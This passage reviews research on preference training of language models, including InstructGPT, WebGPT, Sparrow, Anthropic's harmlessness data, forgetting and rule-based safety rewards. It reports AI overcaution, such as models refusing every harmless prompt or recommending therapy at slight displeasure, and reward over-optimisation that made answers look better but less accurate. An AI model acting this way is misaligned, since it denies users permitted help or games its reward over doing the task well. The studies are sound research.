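In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic dealt with the problem of guessing the user's intention by having the person who made a request also judge the answers. They paid workers to converse with a model of up to 52 billion parameters and ask it for help with tasks of the workers' own choosing. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there. However, someone inventing a task for pay may care less about the result than someone who needs the help.

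The researchers left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' own judgement. The workers' choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time, well below the rates OpenAI got from closely trained labellers. Even so, the workers clearly preferred models trained with RLHF to versions trained without it, and slightly preferred the best model's replies to those of professional writers. This fits the experiments on summaries, where noisy labels did little harm as long as the errors were not all in the same direction.

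Bai and colleagues also updated their models about once a week, so that workers were always comparing replies from a recent policy. With the amount of data held equal, workers preferred a model trained on these comparisons to one trained only on comparisons of earlier models' replies. Later experiments with automatic judges also found an advantage in using recent text.

### Answers with sources

Labellers can't reliably judge a factual answer on a subject they don't know. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) therefore gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links and save quotations, and had it cite those quotations in its answers. A labeller comparing two answers could check each claim against the quotation, which is much quicker than researching the question.

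The questions came mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The model first imitated about 6,000 human demonstrations of browsing and answering, and a reward model learned from about 21,500 comparisons. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the citations so that both sets of answers looked alike.

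WebGPT gives a cleaner estimate than InstructGPT of what human preferences add, because its starting model had already learned from demonstrations of the same task. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the result beat the starting model's answer 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning with PPO against the same reward model won only 58% of the time, and combining the two methods was no better than picking alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward model, and PPO was not the best way to use it, although generating 64 answers to every question takes a lot of compute.

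*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web and show a passage beside its reply. Raters chose between possible replies, and separately judged whether Sparrow had broken particular rules. They preferred Sparrow to versions of the same underlying model that had only been given a prompt. They judged 78% of its answers to factual questions to be plausible and supported by the evidence shown.

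So in about a fifth of cases, the passage did not support the answer or the answer was implausible. A supported answer can also be false, since a model can find a page that backs up a mistake. Asking the model for evidence makes a labeller's job easier, but the reward then depends on whether the labeller questions the source.

### What the preference stage adds to newer models

Developers of open models now sometimes publish results after every stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports them for two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then DPO.

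Language models, not people, made the comparisons. For the larger model's first round of DPO, 24 language models answered each prompt, another model scored the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. Both models then had a round of online DPO, in which they wrote several answers to each prompt themselves and a judge model scored them for helpfulness. The results can therefore show the effect of preference-based fine-tuning, but not the effect of using human preferences.

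The tests in the table correspond roughly to qualities that OpenAI's labellers had recorded. In AlpacaEval, a language model (here GPT-4.1) compares answers to open requests with those of a fixed baseline model. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers meet constraints such as a minimum number of words, and Multi-IF does the same over several turns of conversation.

| Model and test | After SFT | After verifiable rewards | After DPO |
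|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion: AlpacaEval (%) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 |
| 8 billion: IFEval (%) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 |
| 8 billion: Multi-IF (%) | 74.0 | 83.0 | 84.5 |
| 70 billion: AlpacaEval (%) | 22.6 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| 70 billion: IFEval (%) | 83.5 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| 70 billion: Multi-IF (%) | 78.0 | 86.3 | 85.7 |

The preference stage produces most of the improvement in how much a judge likes the answers, but little of the improvement in following instructions that a program can check. InstructGPT's labellers had found gains in both. These newer models had already learned most of the checkable skills from earlier training scored by a program.

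Training on verifiable rewards had cut the larger model's average answer length on three chat tests from 367 tokens to 253, and the first round of DPO raised it to 495. Some of the model's 33.5-point gain may therefore come from undoing an effect of the previous stage, or from judges who like longer answers. The alignment stages also made both models decline many more harmless requests.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that studying a single sequence of training stages can't separate the effect of one stage from the effects of earlier ones, so its experiments compare five sequences. Developers rarely make such comparisons with a full-sized model, so the figures for Apertus describe only what DPO added to these two models at that point in their training.

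Preference training can also help a model that has already had a lot of it. Lanchantin and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Llama model, and online DPO raised its AlpacaEval win rate by more than 50 points with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge. When GPT-4o judged the same models, the starting model won 21.3% of comparisons, the model trained offline 38.3% and the model trained online 60.1%. The order was the same, but the gain from online training fell to 39 points, so the size of such improvements depends heavily on the judge.

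The reward model also affects win rates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) kept the reinforcement learning algorithm the same but gave the reward model access to the policy's internal states, so that it could adapt as the policy changed. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary training, or by 2.9 to 6.1 points when corrected for length.

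Other developers use the preference stage for narrower purposes. After supervised fine-tuning, the Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026) got stuck repeating themselves in 13.8% of outputs on average. A short round of preference training reduced this to 1.2%.

*Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested factual answers from the public versions of OLMo 3 Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after each training stage. The version after DPO made more claims that were supported by evidence than the version after supervised fine-tuning, but it also refused more often. Verifiable rewards then raised the share of claims that were supported. The researchers also trained the base model with supervised fine-tuning alone, using answers rewritten to fit what the model already knew. This model made about as many correct claims as the official versions, and a higher share of its claims were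 correct than in any of them. Better demonstrations can evidently achieve some of what developers now use later stages for. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, likewise credits supervised fine-tuning with bringing out much of a model's ability.

A preference stage can improve the accuracy of answers as well as change their style. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, barely changed during supervised fine-tuning (50.4% to 50.7%) but rose to 57.3% after APO, probably anchored preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. The Apertus models also improved on knowledge tests during their preference stage. However, DPO added an average of only 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger on six tests that Xu and colleagues had not consulted during development, compared with 5.5 and 5.9 on the tests they had used to guide their work.

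Preference training also narrows the range of what a model is likely to write. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured this in story writing with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue at each token. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%, so neither stage is always the main cause. A narrower range may be what makes an answer relevant to someone with a direct question, but it is a loss for someone who asks for ten different plots, and a judge who reads one answer at a time will not notice that loss.

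## Benchmark tests of language understanding

InstructGPT's win rates can't show whether the model became better at understanding text. Tests with fixed answers are more informative because a wrong answer gets no credit, however well written it is.

There is much less evidence on language understanding than on summarisation and conversation, where several teams trained models on human comparisons and had people judge the results blind. OpenAI tested InstructGPT's language understanding mainly to check whether training had harmed it. In the early trial of semantic parsing, human judgements raised the score by only one point. Most later researchers used correct labels or a language model's judgements instead of human preferences.

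### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues called InstructGPT's drops in performance on public datasets an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability on other tasks from training a model to behave as people want. They worried that a large loss would encourage people to use models without such training.

SQuAD asks questions about a passage, and DROP asks questions that require counting or comparing figures in one. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. These are the scores of the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

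| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, version 2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Entailment (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| Sentiment (% correct) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

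After PPO, sentiment classification scores stayed the same and entailment scores rose by about 10 points. The entailment test has only 277 questions, however, so each score has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The large losses were on tests where the model writes out an answer instead of choosing a label.

Some of those losses may therefore come from how the model words its answers. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected one. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 came second", the answer is right, but only three of its seven words match, so it scores 0.6. Ouyang and colleagues did not separate wordier answers from wrong ones. Wordiness can't explain the loss on HellaSwag, where the model chooses between given endings, but that loss was small.

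### Mixing pretraining text back in

The researchers repaired most of the damage by adding a term to the training objective, so that the policy maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(x)]

The first average is the usual penalised reward over customers' prompts and the policy's answers. The second is over passages x from the pretraining data, and raising it means giving those passages a higher probability, so the model continues its pretraining while it learns the new task. Setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO. In tests on the smallest model, γ values of 20 or more reversed the declines in performance on SQuAD and DROP, and the researchers chose 27.8 for all model sizes. Mixing in pretraining data doubled the training time but made little difference to labellers' preferences.

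Ouyang and colleagues also tried a larger KL penalty, which seems simpler than mixing in pretraining text. They raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and penalised distance from the original GPT-3, but the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not recover and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still change how it handles other text, such as a passage about a city's population.

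Even with the mixture, the largest model remained about 2 points behind GPT-3 on DROP and 3 on translation. The gaps were wider without examples in the prompt: 59.9 against 64.3 on SQuAD, 34.3 against 38.9 on translation, and 15.2 against 27.5 on DROP. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8 on DROP, so most of that loss probably came from supervised fine-tuning rather than the preference stage. Longer training also lowered the smallest model's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below when training was twice as long.

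### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

InstructGPT scored lower on SQuAD, DROP and translation after plain PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Recent experiments have mostly shown the opposite. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, trying dozens of settings each for GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. With GRPO, the model learned the new task and lost almost nothing on older tests such as HellaSwag. Supervised models that learned the task equally well lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

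Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training text. A task usually has many correct answers. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from text generated by its current policy, so it tends to settle on correct answers close to what it would have written anyway. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever the demonstrator wrote.

The researchers tested the idea on a small image classifier that had to label digits as even or odd, with any even digit accepted as a label for an image of an even digit. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose the supervised labels to minimise this divergence, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of examples mattered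 more than the algorithm.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar difference with larger models. They trained some models by supervised learning on correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and others by reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded correct answers. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

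| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
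| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. This fits OpenAI's experience that something other than the penalty protected old abilities. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

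Chen and colleagues relate the difference to the two directions of KL divergence. If π\* is the best policy, supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(π\*‖π) and reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π\*). The first is an average over the demonstrations, so the loss is high where the model assigns low probability to demonstrated text, and training may take probability from old skills to raise it. The second is an average over the policy's own text, so training can move one part of the distribution and leave the rest alone. In a simulation with bell curves, this happened only when the policy had separate peaks for the old knowledge and the new task. With a single peak, supervised fine-tuning caused slightly less forgetting. The researchers think real language models are more like the case with separate peaks.

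Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that these comparisons used poor settings for supervised fine-tuning. They repeated the worst case in the table, Llama on general knowledge, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment, accepting a score 1 point lower on the new task preserved 9 points on the old ones. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training a model on answers it wrote itself, but the model learned too little. Smaller batches may make up for this, because the model is updated more often in each pass through the data.

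Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy method of learning from demonstrations was less sensitive to its settings than supervised fine-tuning, but models trained with it could still forget badly. On-policy training therefore looks like a safer default, not a requirement for keeping old skills. It may also be slower. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a small Qwen model's internal circuits, but the model took longer to learn the new task.

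The demonstrations a model learns from also affect how much it forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model learned from the same answers, written by a larger Qwen model. The Qwen model forgot less than the Gemma model, and it beat the reinforcement learning models on one hard science test. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that retraining on some material from earlier tasks is by itself a strong defence against forgetting. This method closely resembles InstructGPT's pretraining mixture.

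The rewards in the experiments by Shenfeld and Chen came from checking whether an answer was correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, give a reason this might matter. They study a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways, such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4", and outputs the highest-scoring wording. They split each wording's score into a part for its meaning, which all wordings of that answer share, and a part for its style.

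Suppose the right answer to a question is "no", and a classifier scores every wording of "no" at 1.0 and every wording of "yes" at 0.8. It chooses the wording with the highest score, so it answers correctly. It then learns a new task from a teacher who always writes "Yes" and never "Yep", which raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Yep" by 0.5. The average score for wordings of "yes" is still 0.8, but "Yes" now scores 1.3, so the classifier chooses it. The classifier now gives the wrong answer because it learned a preference about style, although every example from the teacher was correct.

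Liang and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning can cause such errors when the teacher's stylistic preference is stronger for one answer than the other and the new task's prompts are off-centre in a particular sense. A reward for correctness gives every wording of the right answer the same score, so it creates no such preference in a classifier that starts without one. The proof covers only a linear classifier, but it suggests why results with right-or-wrong rewards may not carry over to RLHF. People care about style when they choose between answers, and a reward model fitted to their choices will learn their stylistic preferences.

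### Reinforcement learning from correct labels

The best-known gains from PPO on understanding tasks also come from rewarding correct answers. In *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 separately on each task in the GLUE benchmark. These tasks include judging sentiment, entailment and whether two sentences mean the same thing. For classification, the reward was 1 for the right label, 0 for the wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

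PPO averaged 84.8 (84.6 in the paper's text), compared with 78.5 for supervised fine-tuning and 82.1 for BERT-large, a much smaller Google model from 2018. The reward came from the same labels that the supervised model learned from, and nobody compared outputs to produce it. The result therefore supports reinforcement learning as a way to learn from labelled data, but does not show whether human preferences improve understanding.

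The size of the gain is also doubtful. On the official test of film-review sentiment, the supervised model scored 73.8 and the PPO model 96.4. On the validation examples for the same task, they scored 96.4 and 96.1. The supervised model's fall of more than 20 points between two samples of similar reviews looks more like a fault in one run than a failure to understand reviews. PPO's average lead over the same tasks is about 2 points on the validation data, compared with 6 on the official tests. The smaller figure isn't fully reliable either, because the researchers used the validation data to choose their settings, but they did so for both methods.

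PPO's advantage came partly from following the required format. After training on film reviews, the models had to rate Amazon reviews from 1 to 5. The PPO model was right 39% of the time and the original model 27%. The supervised model was right less than 1% of the time, often because it didn't switch to the 1-to-5 scale.

Somayajula and colleagues used SQuAD's own metrics as the reward, and PPO reached an F1 of 81.8, against 76.5 for supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's SQuAD score had fallen with PPO. The models and test conditions differed, so only the directions of change are comparable, but they show how much PPO's effect depends on the reward.

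In a further experiment, closer to RLHF, GPT-4o ranked responses to 5,000 film reviews, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Each response consisted of a verdict and an explanation. PPO with this reward raised the average rating GPT-4o gave the explanations from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5 but cut the accuracy of the verdicts from 96.4% to 89.7%. The rankings had placed every correct verdict above every incorrect one, so the loss of accuracy must have come from fitting the reward model or training against it. The researchers suspect too little data and over-optimisation. The experiment covered a single task and used a model as the judge, but training clearly made the answers look better while making them less accurate.

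### Implied meaning

Training on human preferences might help models more with understanding what people mean but don't say. If Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he replies "I have to work", he has declined. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implied yes or no. For most models, they checked whether the model gave the correct answer, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

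Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 57.7% and other pretrained models did about as well. Flan-T5, fine-tuned on research datasets with one instruction per dataset, scored 60.8%. OpenAI's models trained on a separate instruction for each training example scored between 70.6% and 72.3%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%. Part of the gap came from how well the models recognised the task. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-3 rose to 68.7%, within 6 points of text-davinci-001, the weakest of OpenAI's completion models in the five-example test.

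It is unclear whether human feedback caused the gain. Ruis and colleagues note that OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models, and its method for text-davinci-001 and 002 was not technically RLHF. Feedback could have helped, since people who choose between replies will often reward the one that recognises an implied meaning, but the varied instructions might explain the gain without any preferences.

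Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, avoided this problem by using open models whose versions after pretraining, SFT and DPO were all published. Their test gives two replies to the same remark. For example, when asked "Are you going to the gym?", one colleague says "Yes, I've been slacking off lately", and another says "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model explains what each speaker intends and why someone might choose that reply. GPT-4.1 then compares the explanations from different training stages, using reference explanations that GPT-4o wrote and three people checked.

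The DPO version beat the SFT version in all six models, with win rates from 55% to 92%. This is the most direct evidence that preference-based fine-tuning helps with implied meaning, and human ratings on a sample of the data agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's. However, the test scores written explanations, and preference training is known to make writing more appealing to judges. In the largest OLMo 2 model, SFT made the explanations worse than the pretrained model's, and the DPO version then won 92% of comparisons with the SFT version. It seems unlikely that the model lost its understanding of hints and sarcasm during SFT and regained it during DPO. It is at least as plausible that training changed how fully the model explained itself. Running the yes/no test on the same series of models would help to distinguish between these explanations.

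### Clinical tasks, from simple labels to judgement

If training on preferences helps mainly where quality is hard to define, it should improve simple classification less than tasks that need judgement. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on both kinds of task. The simplest task was to identify patients with a urinary tract infection using a fixed rule, which required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. The others were answering open-ended medical exam questions, summarising hospital discharge notes, and sorting patients' messages by urgency and by whether a doctor or a medical assistant should reply.

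| Task and measure | Llama 3 8B: start, SFT, DPO | Mistral 7B: start, SFT, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Infection by fixed rule (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Exam questions (% correct) | 7, 28, 36 | 22, 33, 40 |
| Summaries (rating out of 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Who should reply (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Urgency (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

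As expected, DPO did not improve simple classification. Choosing between two labels is no easier than writing one, so there is hardly any generation–verification gap. But SFT had already reached 0.97 or 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement, so this is a weak test of whether DPO's benefit depends on that gap.

Deciding who should reply to a message is also a two-label classification task, and DPO produced the largest F1 gains there. Unlike the other two-label task, which follows a rule that fits in a sentence, it depends on a doctor's sense of what a message requires. Classifying urgency also takes judgement, but only Llama improved at it.

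Few of these "preferences" were preferences in the RLHF sense. For the infections, messages and exam questions, each pair consisted of a right answer and a wrong one. For the summaries, the preferred text came from GPT-4 and the rejected text from Llama 2. GPT-4 also graded the results, so a model could score well by learning to imitate GPT-4's writing. The exam results are more convincing because physicians graded them. They show that a model can learn from a right diagnosis paired with a wrong one, without anyone having to choose between two acceptable answers.

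Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, while the contrast in DPO lets a model recognise more complex patterns. They did not test this explanation, and the DPO models had also received a second round of training on the same cases.

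## Tests of declining inappropriate, irrelevant and unanswerable requests

The best response to some requests is to decline them, but benchmarks with fixed answers are designed as if every question should be answered. A request for help with a robbery is inappropriate, since a model could help but shouldn't. A question about someone's tax return is harmless but irrelevant if they ask a shop's customer-service assistant. The question of why Columbus sailed to America in 2015 is unanswerable because he didn't sail there that year.

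Declining the robbery request requires a model to recognise harm. Declining the tax question requires information about what the operator wants, and handling the Columbus question requires some knowledge of history. Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at the others, but people who say that RLHF teaches models to reject inappropriate queries often don't distinguish between them.

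### What InstructGPT did with harmful requests

Ouyang and colleagues did not train InstructGPT to refuse requests, although it is often cited as evidence that RLHF teaches refusal. Their labellers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and the researchers let the model carry out requests for harmful or dishonest text. They explain that the harm depends on how the text is used, and that abusive text, for example, is useful to someone building an abuse filter. They planned to train refusals later, and expected that different applications would need different settings and that a model might start refusing innocent requests.

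In one test, models had to continue the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive. When the prompt also asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3, but it had no advantage without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, as one would expect from a model trained to follow whatever instructions it is given.

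Labellers marked fewer of InstructGPT's answers as inappropriate for a customer assistant, but this judgement of the answers doesn't show that the model declined any requests. Sexual content, violent content and harmful advice were too rare in the customers' data for a meaningful comparison.

### Harmlessness comparisons

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons specifically about harm. Crowd workers tried to get the model to produce abuse or help with harmful plans. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that response. For training, the other response counted as the better one. For example, if one response gives a plan for a robbery and the other declines, the worker chooses the plan, and the reward model learns to score the refusal higher.

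The researchers collected about 44,000 of these comparisons, along with about 118,000 on helpfulness. They trained some models on helpfulness alone and others on both. Workers found it far easier to get harmful responses from the helpfulness-only models, and the models trained on both were still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which builds on this work, describes the difference in harmfulness as significant. Both kinds of model were trained with RLHF, so the difference must come mainly from the harmlessness data. This is good evidence that human comparisons can teach a model to refuse, and that helpfulness comparisons alone are not enough.

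A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, usually scoring the more harmful response higher. One trained only on harmlessness comparisons did equally badly on helpfulness. Reward models trained on a mixture could learn both, and larger ones were better at it. When Bai and colleagues increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest reward model and by 1.5% in the largest.

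Early versions of the policy gave exaggerated responses to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this was over-optimisation for harmlessness. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising suspicious requests and replying "I can't answer that". Being helpful is harder to learn, so the policy became too cautious before it had learned to be helpful enough.

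The way workers collected the data made this worse. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. Because workers always continued from the more harmful response, the later turns showed the model what to avoid but contained few good replies to harmful requests. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem. The researchers recommend having workers choose the best response, although in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful responses and reward harmless ones at the same time.

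### Rules and requests outside a system's job

DeepMind's Sparrow had 23 written rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have a body. Glaese and colleagues showed each participant one rule and asked them to get Sparrow to break it, then to judge whether Sparrow had done so. They trained a rule reward model to predict these judgements. During reinforcement learning, they added the preference model's score to the average rule score, after rescaling both to a similar range. They also gave small automatic rewards for valid and concise text.

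Sparrow also wrote eight candidate replies to each message and sent the one with the highest combined score:

score = σ(r − r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the candidate's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score on a validation set, and each p is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules. Suppose there are four rules, and a detailed reply to a medical question scores 1 above average for preference. It follows three of the rules with probability 0.95 and the rule against medical advice with probability 0.1, so its combined score is 0.73 × 0.54, or about 0.40. A reply suggesting a doctor scores 0.5 below average for preference but follows every rule with probability 0.98. Its combined score is 0.37, so Sparrow would choose the detailed reply. If the detailed reply's probability of following the medical rule were 0.05, its score would drop to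 0.33 and Sparrow would send the user to a doctor.

People who tried to make the best version of Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, much less often than with the untrained baselines. This rate is a poor guide to how often Sparrow breaks rules with ordinary users, since most of them aren't trying to make it do so. Training on preferences alone made rule-breaking more common, which is consistent with the Anthropic result.

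Several of the rules define what Sparrow is for rather than what is harmful. It may discuss biology, the law or investment in general terms, but it should send people elsewhere for medical or legal advice and should not give financial advice at all. These rules test fairly directly whether a model can learn to decline requests outside its job, but training did not reduce violations of the rules on medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support such advice and because they had collected less data on these rules. Many of the people who chose between replies had also never worked on the rule task, so they may have unknowingly rewarded advice that broke a rule.

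Sparrow had a rule about staying on topic too, but it applied to Sparrow's own statements. To help the preference model penalise irrelevant replies, the researchers added a reply from another conversation to every comparison. This teaches a model to give relevant answers, but not whether to decline irrelevant questions.

Bai and colleagues tried to detect unusual requests without any preference training. They recorded the language model's internal activations for ordinary helpfulness prompts and measured how far a new prompt's activations were from the usual pattern. Given one harmful prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best version of this method gave the harmful one the larger distance about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%. They suggest the same method could flag off-topic requests, but they tested it only on harmful ones. There is therefore very little evidence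 that RLHF teaches models to decline irrelevant requests.

### ChatGPT and the cost of caution

When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it said the dialogue format let the chatbot reject inappropriate requests, answer follow-up questions and challenge incorrect premises. OpenAI also credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output, but gave no figures for either claim.

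ChatGPT was trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. People wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. A refusal earned reward if they ranked it above a reply that complied. OpenAI also ran a separate moderation system that warned about or blocked some unsafe content, so RLHF alone did not determine what users saw. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

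The second problem, over-refusal, is easy to underestimate because most requests that look alarming are harmless. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such requests, 100 are harmful. A cautious model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones makes 95 correct refusals and 270 wrong ones, so 74% of its refusals are mistakes. A more discriminating model that refuses 88% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones makes 88 correct refusals and 36 wrong ones, so 29% of its refusals are mistakes.

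| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 74% |
| Discriminating | 88 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 29% |

The discriminating model answers 234 more harmless requests than the cautious model, but also seven more harmful ones. That would be a good trade-off if the seven asked for insults, but a terrible one if they asked how to make a weapon that could kill thousands. The proportion of harmful requests also matters. If half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, only 24% of the cautious model's refusals would be wrong, so a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts can make a model look much better than its users would find it.

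### Human labels against written rules

OpenAI later measured both kinds of mistake in a controlled comparison. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained large models in three ways. The first used only helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests. The second added human ratings of responses to about 6,700 safety-related prompts. Labellers rated four responses to each prompt from 1 (disallowed content) to 7 (a perfect refusal of a harmful request), and the researchers converted these ratings into comparisons to train an ordinary reward model.

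The third model replaced the human safety ratings with written rules. A language model read each response and estimated the probability that simple statements about it were true, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgemental". The total reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where r is the score from the helpfulness reward model, each φ is mostly one of these probabilities, and each w is a weight. The researchers fitted the weights to generated responses that the rules had already put in order, using the loss

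loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the other. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a program. The helpfulness model scores an answer at 0.6 and a refusal at 0.5, so the loss is 0.9. Suppose also that the statement "refuses" has a weight of −2 for harmless requests, and a probability of 0.95 for the refusal and 0.02 for the answer. Adding the weight times the probability to each score gives −1.40 for the refusal and 0.56 for the answer, which reduces the loss to zero.

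The first model trained with human ratings had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Labellers had been told to collect varied responses but not how often to include a refusal of a harmless request, and only a third of the harmless prompts had one. Refusals therefore appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety data made up just 1% of the comparisons. Mu and colleagues corrected the data by hand, adding a bad refusal to every harmless prompt, and used the corrected version for the results below.

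Researchers on the team judged responses without knowing which model had written them. They also used automatic graders on unsafe-looking prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words.

| Safety training | Human judges: no disallowed content (%) | Human judges: harmless prompts not refused (%) | WildChat: no disallowed content (%) | XSTest: not refused (%) |
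|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 98.1 | 69.3 | 99.5 |
| Human ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Written rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 99.5 |

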